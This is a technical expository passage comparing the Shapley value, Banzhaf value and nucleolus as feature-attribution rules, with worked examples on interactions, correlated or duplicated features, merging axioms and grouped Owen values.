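The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the nucleolus satisfy different axioms, but they often give exactly the same credits. For the flats, they differ by less than 3 points on any feature, although area and rooms overlap by 45 points. The difference comes entirely from the interaction dividend of −8 for all three features together, not from this overlap.

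If that dividend were zero, the three features together would be worth 93 instead of 85, and every other worth would stay the same.

| Rule | Total worth | Area | Rooms | District |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three rules | 93 | 42.5 | 31.5 | 19 |
| Shapley | 85 | 39.8 | 28.8 | 16.3 |
| Banzhaf | 85 | 40.5 | 29.5 | 17 |
| nucleolus | 85 | 38.5 | 27.5 | 19 |

When the total drops from 93 back to 85, the Shapley and Banzhaf values each lower all three credits evenly. The nucleolus lowers the credits for area and rooms by 4 points each and leaves the district's unchanged. Rooms alone and area with district have the largest excesses, so these two coalitions split the loss of 8 equally, and the credit for rooms falls by 4. Area alone and rooms with district have the next largest excesses and also split the loss equally, so the credit for area falls by 4. These two reductions account for the whole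 loss, so the district loses nothing.

### Why the rules agree in pairwise games

In a *pairwise game*, which game theorists call 2-additive, the dividends of all sets of three or more features are zero. The flats with a total of 93 are an example. So is every game with only two features, which is why the three rules agreed about the unused feature x₂ in both the conditional and the interventional game. Delbianco and Tohmé prove that the nucleolus equals the Shapley value in every pairwise game, whatever the signs of the dividends.

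The Banzhaf value is the easy part. Its share of a dividend, d(T)/2^(|T|−1), equals the Shapley share, d(T)/|T|, when T is a single feature or a pair. The two first differ for three features, at a quarter and a third. In a pairwise game, both rules therefore give

$$\phi_i=d(i)+\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}d(ij)$$

For the nucleolus, suppose the features are split into a coalition S and the rest, S̄, and let c(S) be the sum of the dividends of all pairs with one member on each side. The Shapley value gives the members of S every dividend inside S plus half of c(S), so the excess of S is −c(S)/2. S̄ has the same excess because the same pairs cross the split.

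Now take any efficient attribution x. The two excesses have a fixed sum:

$$e(S,x)+e(\bar S,x)=v(S)+v(\bar S)-v(N)=-c(S)$$

Moving credit into S lowers the excess of S and raises that of S̄ by the same amount, so no attribution can lower both.

Suppose an efficient attribution differs from the Shapley value. Among the coalitions whose credit has changed, pick one with the largest excess under the Shapley value. Its complement had the same excess, and one of the two now has a larger one. Every coalition that had a larger excess to begin with is unchanged. The new attribution is therefore worse at the first place where the two ordered lists of excesses differ, which means that the Shapley value is the nucleolus. (Delbianco and Tohmé finish the proof with Kohlberg's criterion instead. The coalitions above any threshold come in complementary pairs, and equal weights on these pairs cover every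 feature equally.)

The proof also shows that ε* is minus half the smallest c(S). For the flats with a total of 93, the smallest c(S) is −45 + 8 = −37, for the split between rooms and the other two features, so ε* is 18.5. The core is non-empty only if no split has a negative sum. ε* can be harder to compute than the nucleolus itself. The nucleolus is a simple sum of dividends, but when the dividends have both signs, finding the smallest c(S) is as hard as the maximum-cut problem, which has no known fast general method.

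Analysts who can't evaluate every coalition sometimes fit a formula with one term per feature and one per pair, then work with that formula. Its nucleolus always equals its Shapley value, so computing the nucleolus adds no information, even if the nucleolus of the original game is quite different. The theorem is also useful for testing software. Delbianco and Tohmé caught the faulty freezing rule on two small games that are both pairwise, so anyone can calculate the right answer from the dividends without solving a linear program.

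### Agreement outside pairwise games

The result predates its use in feature attribution. Kar, Mitra and Mutuswami (2005), in *On the coincidence of the Prenucleolus and the Shapley Value*, credit Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) with the first version and prove a more general one. Their condition is that, for each feature i, when the other features are divided into two groups, the marginal contributions of i to the two groups add up to a constant cᵢ that is the same for every division.

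Under this condition, the Shapley value of i is cᵢ/2. In any order of arrival and its reverse, i joins two groups that together make up all the other features, so its contributions in the two orders average cᵢ/2. The Banzhaf value is also cᵢ/2, because it weights all coalitions equally and they can be paired in the same way.

With three features, the condition holds exactly when the triple's dividend is zero. With four or more, it also holds for some games with nonzero dividends for sets of three or more features, as long as these dividends balance. One example is the four-feature game that is worth 1 when an odd number of features are known and 0 otherwise. Its dividend is 4 for every triple and −8 for the full set, yet adding it to any pairwise game doesn't change the credits under any of the three rules. A nonzero dividend for some set of three or more features is therefore necessary for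 the rules to disagree, but not sufficient.

The Shapley value and the nucleolus can also agree when the condition fails. Kar and colleagues give an example that amounts to a council whose members have 2, 2, 1 and 1 votes and need 4 to pass a motion. Both rules give ⅓, ⅓, ⅙ and ⅙. The Banzhaf values are ½, ½, ¼ and ¼, which are in the same proportions but add up to 1.5.

Yokote, Funaki and Kamijo (2017) show in *Coincidence of the Shapley value with other solutions satisfying covariance* that, when there are three features and none is worth anything alone, the Shapley value and the nucleolus agree only if the game is symmetric or meets the condition of Kar and colleagues. Subtracting each feature's own worth brings any game into this form and lowers each feature's credit by the same amount under both rules. So with three features, the two rules agree only if the triple's dividend is zero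 or the three pairs have equal dividends. A game estimated from data will rarely satisfy either condition exactly, unless something about the model guarantees it.

### Linear models at any correlation

A linear model does guarantee it in the variance game of Delbianco and Tohmé, which holds removed features at a fixed baseline. With coefficients βᵢ and covariances σᵢⱼ, the worth of a coalition is

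$$v(S)=\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i x_i\Big)=\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i^2\sigma_{ii}+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}2\beta_i\beta_j\sigma_{ij}$$

The variance of a sum contains only terms for single features and pairs, so the game is pairwise. Each feature keeps its own term and gets half of each pair's:

$$\phi_i=\beta_i^2\sigma_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}\beta_i\beta_j\sigma_{ij}=\beta_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,f(x))$$

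This credit is a feature's coefficient times the feature's covariance with the prediction. All three rules give it at any correlation, even between exact copies. Statisticians already knew it as one way of dividing up the variance in a regression.

The exam example illustrates the formula. Homework and studying are worth 4 points each and the review session 2, and students who do the homework tend to study but skip the session. Suppose, for simplicity, that attendance is uncorrelated with studying. The single dividends are 4 for homework, 4 for studying and 1 for the session. The pair dividends are +4 for homework with studying, −2 for homework with the session, and 0 for studying with the session. The total variance is 11, and the credits are 5 for homework, 6 for studying and 0 for the session.

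The session gets no credit, although it adds 2 points for everyone who attends. Attendance is uncorrelated with the total score because those who attend have often missed the homework points. All three rules give the session zero, so an analyst who thinks zero is wrong has to change the game.

The phone-price model from the same paper is of this kind, so its nucleolus and Shapley value are identical.

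But a linear model is not enough by itself. Take the model f = x₁ with two unused features, x₂ and x₃, that are noisy measurements of x₁. All three are Gaussian with variance 1. The two measurements each have a correlation of about 0.71 with x₁ and 0.5 with each other. In the baseline game, every rule gives all the credit to x₁. In the conditional game, where the worth is the variance of the expected output given the known features, x₁ is worth 1, each measurement is worth ½, the two together are worth ⅔, and any coalition with x₁ is worth 1. The triple's dividend is ⅓, and the rules separate:

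| Rule | x₁ | x₂ and x₃, each |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.611 | 0.194 |
| Banzhaf | 0.583 | 0.167 |
| nucleolus | 0.667 | 0.167 |

A second measurement of x₁ adds less information about it when the first measurement is known, and none when x₁ itself is known. The overlap between the two measurements therefore depends on a third feature, x₁, and no pairwise game can represent that dependence.

### A product of correlated features

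A small nonlinear model shows how far apart the rules can get. Let

$$f=\frac{x_3(x_1+x_2)}{2}$$

where each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is ρ, and x₃ is independent of both. One can think of x₁ and x₂ as two readings of the same quantity, which the model averages, and of x₃ as a switch that determines whether this quantity raises or lowers the output. The figures that follow are worked calculations, not measurements on a trained model.

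In the conditional game, the worth of S is the variance of the expected output given the features in S, divided by the variance of f. Without x₃, the expected output is always zero, because x₃ is as likely to be +1 as −1. It is also zero given x₃ alone, because x₁ and x₂ both average zero. Given x₃ and x₁, the expected value of x₂ is ρx₁, so the expected output is x₃x₁(1 + ρ)/2, with a variance of (1 + ρ)²/4. The variance of f is (1 + ρ)/2, so this pair is worth (1 + ρ)/2. The pair x₃ and x₂ is worth the same, and all three features together are worth 1.

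The dividends are therefore (1 + ρ)/2 for each of the two pairs that contain x₃, and 1 − (1 + ρ) = −ρ for the triple. The triple's dividend comes only from the correlation between x₁ and x₂.

| Rule | Credit of x₃ | Credit of x₁ and of x₂ | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | (3 + ρ)/6 | (3 − ρ)/12 | 0.50; 0.25 | 0.63; 0.18 | 0.67; 0.17 |
| Banzhaf | (2 + ρ)/4 | 1/4 | 0.50; 0.25 | 0.70; 0.25 | 0.75; 0.25 |
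| nucleolus | (1 + ρ)/2 | (1 − ρ)/4 | 0.50; 0.25 | 0.90; 0.05 | 1; 0 |

(In the last three columns, the first number is the credit of x₃ and the second is that of each other feature.)

The Shapley and Banzhaf rows follow from the dividends. The nucleolus minimizes the largest excess. Feature x₁ has value 0 alone and a leave-one-out contribution of (1 − ρ)/2, and the largest excess is smallest when its credit is halfway between the two, at (1 − ρ)/4. x₂ gets the same credit, and x₃ gets the rest. This holds when ρ is at least −⅓. Below that, x₃ alone would have the largest excess under this split, and the nucleolus gives each feature ⅓.

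At ρ = 0.8, x₁ and x₂ together get 37% of the credit under the Shapley value and 10% under the nucleolus. Someone who reads the nucleolus would conclude that the model depends almost entirely on x₃, although x₃ is worthless without at least one of the other two. At ρ = 1, the game is the same as in the rent example, where the data record the floor area twice. Kar and colleagues use this game too, as an example of disagreement. (They print Shapley values of ⅔, ⅓ and ⅓, which add up to more than 1. The last two should be ⅙.)

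The Banzhaf value of x₁ is ¼ at every correlation. x₁ adds (1 + ρ)/2 when it joins x₃ alone and (1 − ρ)/2 when it joins x₃ and x₂, so a higher correlation raises the first contribution by as much as it lowers the second. The Banzhaf values of all three features add up to 1 + ρ/4 instead of 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 can change whether the Banzhaf or the Shapley rule gives x₃ more credit. At ρ = 0.8, x₃ has a Shapley value of 0.63, a Banzhaf value of 0.70 and a rescaled Banzhaf value of 0.58.

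The three rules agree on the product model at ρ = 0, even though it has interactions. They also agree in the baseline game for a linear model with correlated features, which has no interactions. In the product model, the correlation between x₁ and x₂ combines with each feature's interaction with x₃ to produce a dividend for all three. A model that multiplies three features can make the rules disagree without any correlation. For the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), the Shapley values are 1.83, 1.83 and 1.33, the Banzhaf values are 1.75, 1.75 and 1.25, and the nucleolus is 1.75, 1.75 and 1.5.

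### The same model with removed features set to zero

The dividends change if removed features are set to zero, even with the same model and the same data at ρ = 1, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal. When only x₁ and x₃ are known, the output is x₃x₁/2. This is half the real output, so its variance is a quarter as large, and the pair's worth drops from 1 to ¼. The pairs' dividends are ¼ each, and the triple's dividend changes from −1 to +½.

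| Rule | x₃, conditional | x₁ and x₂, conditional | x₃, set to zero | x₁ and x₂, set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 2/3 | 1/6 each | 5/12 | 7/24 each |
| Banzhaf | 3/4 | 1/4 each | 3/8 | 1/4 each |
| nucleolus | 1 | 0 each | 1/3 | 1/3 each |

The nucleolus and the Banzhaf value both give x₃ more than the Shapley value does in the conditional game, but less when removed features are set to zero.

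Both games have the same structure, which makes the reversal easy to explain. Let w be the worth of x₃ together with one of the other features. It is the only number that varies, because all three features are always worth 1 and the remaining coalitions are worth nothing. The credits of x₃ are

$$\text{Shapley: }\frac{1+w}{3}\qquad\text{Banzhaf: }\frac{1+2w}{4}\qquad\text{nucleolus: }\max\left(w,\tfrac13\right)$$

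All three attributions equal ½ when w is ½, as it is in both games when ρ = 0. As w moves away from ½, the Shapley value changes by a third as much, the Banzhaf value by half as much, and the nucleolus by the full amount until it reaches ⅓. Correlation raises w to (1 + ρ)/2 in the conditional game, because one reading helps to predict the other. When removed features are set to zero, correlation lowers w to 1/(2 + 2ρ), because the two readings reinforce each other in the full model and one reading alone produces a smaller share of the variance.

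In the conditional game, x₁ is dispensable because x₂ can replace it completely. If removed features are set to zero instead, removing x₁ loses three quarters of the variance. Every feature is then close to indispensable, and the nucleolus gives them all equal attributions.

More generally, the sign of the triple's dividend determines the direction of the difference between the nucleolus and the Shapley value. Dehez and Pacini (2025), in *Comparing the nucleolus and the Shapley value of 3-player transferable utility games*, study games in which merging two separate coalitions never lowers their combined worth. They rank the players by what their pairs add beyond the members' separate worths. If the triple's dividend is negative, the nucleolus gives the strongest player at least as much as the Shapley value does, and the weakest player no more. If it is positive, the reverse holds. Here x₃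 is the strongest player in both games, and only the dividend's sign changes. The flats example doesn't meet the merging condition but follows the same pattern. The district gains most from being in a pair, the triple's dividend is −8, and the nucleolus gives the district more than the Shapley value does.

Changing the game moves the nucleolus attribution of x₃ from 1 to ⅓ and its Shapley value from ⅔ to 5/12. At least for this model, the choice of how to fill in removed features therefore affects the nucleolus more than the Shapley value.

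### Three ways of fitting an additive formula

All three rules approximate the game with an additive one, in which each feature adds a fixed amount to any coalition it joins, and use those amounts as the credits. This isn't obvious from their definitions. The rules differ in how they measure the error of the approximation. If the game is already additive, the error is zero and the rules agree.

The Banzhaf values come from a least-squares fit that weights every coalition equally. Hammer and Holzman (1992), in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*, fit the formula a₀ + Σaᵢ, where the sum runs over the known features. The best fit has the same average worth as the game and the same average marginal contribution for each feature, so the slopes aᵢ are the Banzhaf values. Covert and colleagues give the intercept a₀ as the average worth minus half the sum of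 the Banzhaf values. For the flats, that is 52.25 − 43.5 = 8.75.

Banzhaf values don't add up to the total worth because the fitted formula doesn't have to match the true worth when nothing or everything is known. It predicts 8.75 points when nothing is known, where the true worth is 0, and 95.75 when everything is known, where the true worth is 85. Hammer and Holzman also consider the best equally weighted fit that matches the true worth in both cases. They prove that its slopes differ from the Banzhaf values by the same amount for every feature, which is the repair by shifting described earlier.

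Liu and colleagues code a known feature as +½ and a removed one as −½, which eliminates the intercept and leaves the slopes unchanged. Hammer and Holzman prove their result for games with any real-valued worths, although Liu and colleagues say it covers only games whose worths are 0 or 1 and never fall as features are added.

**Shapley.** The fit for the Shapley value must also go through both ends, but it gives some coalitions more weight than others. Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, attribute this result to Charnes and colleagues (1988). The weight of a coalition of s features is proportional to

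$$\frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s-1)!}{(n-2)!}$$

With ten features, the Shapley fit gives a coalition of one or nine 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. (Faigle and Grabisch print the reciprocal of the weight formula, which gives the Shapley value only for up to three features.) With three features, coalitions of one and two have equal weight, so the Shapley and Banzhaf fits for the flats differ only in that the Shapley fit must exactly match the values of the empty and full coalitions.

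The least core and the nucleolus must also match the values of the empty and full coalitions exactly, but they minimise the largest shortfall instead of a sum of squares. For the flats, the Shapley value has a sum of squared errors of 1,998 and a largest shortfall of 23.8, compared with 2,019 and 22.5 for the nucleolus. Each does slightly better on the measure it minimises.

A shortfall counts only when a coalition gets too little, so this looks like a one-sided measure of error. Li and colleagues show that efficiency makes it two-sided. Because the total is fixed, any excess credit for S must come from the other features:

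$$x(S)-v(S)=e(\bar S,x)+\big[v(N)-v(S)-v(\bar S)\big]$$

The least core limits e(S̄, x) to ε*, so it also limits how far S can be over-credited. But the term in brackets makes this limit different for every coalition. The term is +10 for area and rooms together, so the pair may get up to 32.5 points more than its worth. It is −43 for area alone, so area must get at least 20.5 points less than its worth. Li and colleagues regard this term as an obstacle to a faithful fit, and their own nonlinear rules drop both the term and efficiency.

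No choice of weights makes a least-squares fit produce the nucleolus. Faigle and Grabisch prove that least squares with linear constraints always produces a linear rule, and the nucleolus isn't linear. They also prove the converse, that every linear rule comes from some least-squares problem, but this isn't very informative because their proof uses the rule's own output as the target of the fit.

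The approximation view also explains why the rules agree in pairwise games. In these games, the Shapley value gives a coalition and its complement the same error. Moving credit from one feature to another changes neither error if both features are in the coalition or both are in its complement. Otherwise, one error rises and the other falls by the same amount, so the changes in their squares cancel to first order. No such move improves the fit as long as each coalition has the same weight as its complement, whether the weights favour small and large coalitions or treat all sizes alike.

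The quality of the additive fit is an unreliable guide to whether the choice of rule matters. The usual measure of fit is the coefficient of determination, the share of the variation among the worths that the fit explains, which *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) uses for approximations of this kind. The equally weighted fit explains 82% of the variation for the flats, where the rules disagree, but only 75% for the product model at ρ = 0, where they agree exactly. Interactions of any order, including pairs, make the fit worse, but only those of three or more features can separate the rules. Estimating the third-order dividends is therefore a better way to find out whether the choice of rule matters.

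## Copying, merging and grouping correlated features

Data sets often record the same information more than once, such as floor area in both square metres and square feet. An analyst can leave the extra column in, merge the two, or explain them as a group. This choice changes the set of players, which can change the credit of every feature, including those unrelated to the duplicate.

### When a copy has no effect

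If an analyst adds a copied column to a trained model's inputs and the model ignores it, the column adds nothing to any coalition in an interventional game. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) describes the Null Player Out axiom, under which removing such a player leaves all other credits unchanged. The Shapley and Banzhaf values satisfy it. The nucleolus also satisfies it because of its reduced-game property. The null feature receives zero credit, so the worths in the reduced game are the same as before.

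Retraining the model after copying a feature may split the feature's coefficient between the two copies. For a linear model in the variance game with a fixed baseline, all three rules give each feature its coefficient times its covariance with the prediction. Both copies have the same covariance, and their coefficients add up to the old one, so if the predictions stay the same, the copies' total credit doesn't change, and neither does any other feature's. The split between the copies depends on how the fit happened to divide the coefficient.

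In a conditional game, a copy of a feature changes the credits even if the model ignores the copy, because knowing the copy's value reveals the original's. The same is true of predictive-loss games like the one for the flats.

### Two cases with k copies

When there are k copies of a feature and any one of them yields the whole worth of 1, the Shapley value and the nucleolus give each copy 1/k, since both are efficient and treat equal features equally. Each copy's Banzhaf value is 2^(1−k), the probability that all the other copies are left out when a fair coin toss decides whether to include each one. The copies' Banzhaf values add up to 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2 for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

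The rent example is different because a record of the floor area is useful only together with the price per square metre. If the data contain k records of the area, the price adds 1 to any coalition that contains at least one of them. In a random order, at least one record comes before the price with probability k/(k+1), which is the price's Shapley value. If a coin toss decides whether each record is included, at least one is included with probability 1 − 2^(−k), which is the price's Banzhaf value. Under the nucleolus, the price gets all the credit when there are two or more records, because the leave-one-out ceiling then keeps each record at zero.

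| Records of the area | Shapley: price; records together | Banzhaf: price; records together | Nucleolus: price; records together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2; 1/2 | 1/2; 1/2 | 1/2; 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3; 1/3 | 3/4; 1/2 | 1; 0 |
| 3 | 3/4; 1/4 | 7/8; 3/8 | 1; 0 |

The available information is the same in every row, yet the price looks more important each time someone adds a column.

Most features have both substitutes and partners. For the flats, adding a second column with the number of rooms has these effects:

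| Rule | Area | Rooms, all columns | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 39.8 → 31.7 | 28.8 → 36.3 | 16.3 → 17.0 |
| Banzhaf | 40.5 → 28.3 | 29.5 → 29.5 | 17.0 → 18.0 |
| nucleolus | 38.5 → 29.3 | 27.5 → 36.7 | 19.0 → 19.0 |

Area loses between 8 and 12 points under every rule, because it adds little when at least one rooms column is known, and a second rooms column makes that more likely. Under the Shapley value and the nucleolus, most or all of the lost credit goes to rooms. Under the Banzhaf value, the total for rooms stays the same and most of area's lost credit goes to no other feature, so the credits add up to about 76 instead of 87.

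### Lehrer's merging axiom

It is no coincidence that the Banzhaf total for rooms stays at 29.5. Ehud Lehrer (1988) characterised the Banzhaf value with an axiom about merging two players i and j into a single player ij:

$$\beta_i(v)+\beta_j(v)=\beta_{ij}(v')$$

Here v′ is the game in which i and j always join a coalition together. The axiom is also called 2-efficiency, and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) lists it as an alternative to efficiency for feature attribution.

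To see why the Banzhaf value satisfies it, take any coalition S of the other features. Feature i joins S without j half the time and with j half the time, and the same goes for j. Adding their average contributions gives

$$\tfrac12[v(Si)-v(S)+v(Sij)-v(Sj)]+\tfrac12[v(Sj)-v(S)+v(Sij)-v(Si)]=v(Sij)-v(S)$$

which is what the merged feature adds to S. The worths with only one of the two features cancel out. Nothing in this argument requires i and j to be copies, or even correlated.

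In the rent example with two records of the area, each record has a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and the price has 3/4. After the two records are merged, the merged record has a value of 1/2, the sum of their original values, but the price also falls to 1/2. The axiom requires only that the merged feature's value equal that sum, so the values of other features can change.

This also explains why the total falls when there are three records. Each has a credit of 1/8, and merging two of them gives a record with 1/4, as the axiom requires. But the merger also raises the credit of the third record, which wasn't part of it, from 1/8 to 1/4. The total rises from 3/8 to 1/2.

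For the flats, an analyst could merge area and rooms into a single feature called size, worth 65. All three rules agree when there are only two players, so each gives size 70 points and the district 15. Before the merge, the credits for area and rooms added up to 68.7 under the Shapley value, 70 (40.5 + 29.5) under the Banzhaf value and 66 under the nucleolus. Merging lowers the district's credit by 1.3 under the Shapley value, 2 under the Banzhaf value and 4 under the nucleolus.

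An efficient rule cannot satisfy the merging axiom together with equal treatment and the null-feature axiom, as the rent example shows. If the price merges with one record of the area, the merged feature is worth 1 on its own and the other record becomes null, so the merged feature must get 1. By the merging axiom, the price and the first record had 1 between them before the merge, which leaves 0 for the second record. Merging the price with the second record shows in the same way that the first record gets 0. But if the two records merge, the merged record and the price are each worth nothing without the other, so each must get 1/2. The two records therefore had 1/2 between them before the merge, which contradicts the result that each gets 0.

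Rescaling the Banzhaf values to make them efficient must therefore break the merging axiom. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) gives the example of a vote that passes only if all n members agree. Each member's normalised Banzhaf value is 1/n, and if k members merge, the new bloc gets 1/(n − k + 1). If three of four members merge, their joint share falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The same happens under the Shapley value.

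### What many copies do to the total

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) study players who copy what they own and take part under several names in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. They call a rule *replication robust* if replicating this way never increases the player's total credit. Their theorems cover submodular games, in which a player's marginal contribution never rises as the coalition grows.

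In one example, a player adds 3 alone, 2 when one of the two other players is present, and 1 when both are. Its Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 2. When a copy of the player is added, the total Shapley value of the player and its copy rises to 2.33, while their total Banzhaf value stays at 2. With a second copy, the totals are 2.5 and 1.5. As the number of copies grows, the Shapley total approaches 3, the player's worth alone, and the Banzhaf total approaches zero. Leave-one-out contributions drop to zero with the first copy.

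When a feature has many copies, one of them almost certainly comes first in a random order and adds what the feature is worth alone, so the Shapley total for the copies approaches that amount. This part of the argument doesn't need submodularity, so it also covers the rent example, where a record of the area is worth nothing alone and the total for the records falls towards zero. Copying therefore raises the total of a feature that has substitutes and lowers the total of one that needs a partner.

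In any game, the Banzhaf total for k copies of a feature is k/2^(k−1) times the feature's original value. The Banzhaf value is therefore replication robust whenever the original value isn't negative. But the total shrinks to zero as k grows, so it is a poor measure of how much the information matters.

In real data, columns are more often near-copies than exact copies. Han and colleagues prove that k + 1 near-copies get at most (k + 1)ε more in total than exact copies would, if each near-copy adds at most ε once another is present and otherwise adds as much as an exact copy. The results for exact copies are therefore a good guide to columns that differ only by a little noise.

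They also tested the theory on a simulated market where sellers supply training data for a model. With forest-cover records and two sets of images, the Shapley share of a seller who copied its data grew with the number of copies, but the Banzhaf share did not. They repair the Shapley value by reducing the weight of small coalitions, which makes it replication robust but no longer efficient. For the flats, the repaired shares add up to only 65 of the 85 points.

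### Should a copy dilute the credit?

Han and colleagues want to stop the total for a set of copies from rising. In *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) argue for a different requirement, that each column's credit should not fall when someone adds a copy of it. If several genes carry the same information about a disease, they argue, a scientist using a model to learn about that disease should consider all of them important.

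In their example, the target is true if f₁ is true and at least one of f₂ and f₃ is true. A coalition's worth is how much information it carries about the target. The Shapley values are 0.65 for f₁ and 0.15 for each of the others. After they add three copies of f₁, each of the four identical columns gets 0.15, while f₂ and f₃ get 0.18 each and move to the top of the ranking. Similarly, if a scientist suspected that one mechanism caused a disease and measured many of its proteins, each protein would rank low.

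But the four columns still total about 0.59, compared with 0.65 before. Most of the apparent loss comes from listing the copies separately, and someone who added the four values would still rank the mechanism first.

Catav and colleagues propose three axioms for games in which adding a feature never lowers the worth:

- The importance of a feature is at least its leave-one-out contribution.
- Removing other features never raises it.
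- The scores are the smallest ones that satisfy these two conditions.

Only one rule satisfies all three, and it gives each feature its *largest* marginal contribution to any coalition:

$$I_i=\max_S\, m_i(S)$$

To see why, we can remove every feature except i and the coalition to which i adds the most. That largest contribution is now i's leave-one-out contribution, so i's importance must be at least that high. Putting the other features back can't lower i's importance.

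Adding a copy of a feature never changes these scores. In the rent example, the price and every record of the area get 1, however many records there are. However, the scores no longer divide the total among the features. For the flats, area gets 70, rooms get 58 and the district gets 20, which adds up to 148 when only 85 points are available. This is unavoidable, because two copies that each keep full credit for the same information must together get more credit than that information contributes.

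Catav and colleagues tested the rule on data from 571 breast cancer patients and 50 genes. They copied the top-ranked gene three times and measured how much the ranking changed. For the three highest-ranked genes, the distance between the old and new rankings was 1.00 under the Shapley value and 0 (no change) under their own rule. The gene that had been third moved to first place under the Shapley value. Scoring each gene by its worth alone was just as stable, as expected, because that score ignores all other features. It also did about as well as the new rule at ranking genes with a known link to the disease, so this data set is a weak test of whether the new rule handles interactions.

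*Feature Importance* (2023) also treats the effect of correlation as a defect. It says that Shapley values, like leave-one-out contributions, suffer from "correlation distortion".

The opposite intuition is that redundant features should get less credit. An engineer choosing which columns to pay for has little use for a second record of the area, and a buyer of data should not pay twice for the same rows. Il Idrissi and colleagues report that proportional marginal effects, which give no credit to a correlated feature the model doesn't use, measured importance more accurately than the Shapley value in studies with highly correlated features.

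I don't think these intuitions conflict, because they apply to different uses. Giving every copy full credit suits someone who wants a list of genes to test in the laboratory, but it would mislead anyone who needs the credits to add up to a total.

### One player per group

One way to avoid counting the same information several times is to put correlated features into groups and treat each group as a single player. The worth of a set of groups is the worth of all the features in them. Game theorists call the resulting game the *quotient game*.

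In the rent example, the records of the area form one group and the price another. Each group gets 1/2 under all three rules, and adding more copies of the area doesn't change this split. Grouping also removes the disagreement over the model x₃(x₁ + x₂)/2. If x₁ and x₂ are treated as one player, all three rules give 1/2 to that player and 1/2 to x₃, whatever the correlation between x₁ and x₂.

In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove that if groups of features are independent of each other, the interventional and conditional games give every set of groups the same worth, just as they do for independent single features. Grouping can therefore also remove the need to choose between the two games. The result holds however strong the correlations are within each group.

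Adding up single-feature credits doesn't have the same effect. Miroshnikov and colleagues use the model x₂x₃, where x₁ is unused but correlated with x₂, and x₃ is independent of both. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standard Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8, x₃ has mean zero, and all three features equal 1. The output of 1 is then divided as follows:

| How the credit of a group is computed | x₁ and x₂ | x₃ |
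|---|---|---|
| Shapley values added up, interventional game | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley values added up, conditional game | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| one player per group, either game | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The sums are the same in both games if the model is additive across independent groups, meaning it has no interactions between features from different groups. With Banzhaf values, the conditional sum here would also be 0.50, because the merging axiom covers groups of two.

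Grouping also saves computation. Ten groups have 1,024 coalitions, even if they contain a hundred features. But the analyst gets no credits for single features. In the United States, lenders must tell rejected applicants which attributes counted against them, and a group of ten loosely related columns may be too vague to meet this requirement.

### The Owen and Banzhaf–Owen values

The Owen value assigns credit to individual features as the Shapley value does, but uses only orders of arrival in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. The groups arrive in random order, and so do the members within each group. A feature therefore never joins a coalition that contains only part of another group.

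Suppose there are g groups and feature i belongs to a group of s features. Let R be a set of r other groups, Q_R all the features in them, and T a set of t other members of i's own group. Then

$$\text{Ow}_i=\sum_R\sum_T\frac{r!\,(g-r-1)!}{g!}\cdot\frac{t!\,(s-t-1)!}{s!}\;m_i(Q_R\cup T)$$

The Banzhaf–Owen value replaces the two fractions with 1/2^(g−1) and 1/2^(s−1). This is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each other group, to decide whether all or none of its features are known, and one for each other member of i's own group, to decide whether that feature is known. If every group contains one feature, the two rules become the ordinary Shapley and Banzhaf values.

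When k records of the area form one group, the Owen value gives 1/2 to the price and 1/(2k) to each record. The records' total is always 1/2, which equals their group's value in the quotient game. Miroshnikov and colleagues call this equality the *quotient game property*. Unlike the ordinary Shapley value, the Owen value has this property in every game.

The Banzhaf–Owen value also gives the price feature a credit of 1/2 for any number of records, so copying a record doesn't reduce it. But with k records, each gets 2^(−k), so three records get only 3/8 in total. Coin tosses inside the group dilute the credit just as they do without groups. A rule that uses coin tosses between groups and random orders within them avoids this and gives each record 1/(2k).

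Kamijo's two-step Shapley value takes less computation. It first divides the group's own worth among its members as if no other features existed, then splits equally among them whatever else the group gets. For the flats, with area and rooms in one group, it gives 40 to area and 30 to rooms, where the Owen values are 40.5 and 29.5. Its disadvantage is that the equal split also gives a share to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition.

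### How the choice of groups moves the result

Someone has to choose the groups for all these methods, and that choice can matter more than the choice of rule. The table shows Owen values for the rent example with two records of the area.

| Groups | Price | Area in square metres | Area in square feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (Shapley value) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| the two areas together | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
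| price with area in square metres | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

In the last row, two columns with identical information get 1/4 and 0. The price and the area in square metres together predict the rent completely, so the area in square feet, which is outside their group, adds nothing. An analyst who grouped columns by source, for example because the price and the metric area came from the same agency, could produce this unequal split without noticing. The Banzhaf–Owen value gives the same credits for both groupings.

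The choice of grouping matters less for the flats. There are three ways to pair two of the three features, and each feature's Owen value varies by at most 2 points across these pairings.

Grouping features by statistical dependence avoids the worst groupings, but the result depends on how dependence is measured. Miroshnikov and colleagues generated data with seven features in three independent groups of four, one and two. Some of the dependencies were nonlinear, including a sine curve and a noisy circle. Clustering with the *maximal information coefficient*, a measure based on mutual information that also detects nonlinear relationships, recovered the three groups exactly. Ordinary correlation, with the same cutoff of 0.7 on the dissimilarity scale, produced six groups and kept only one pair of features together.

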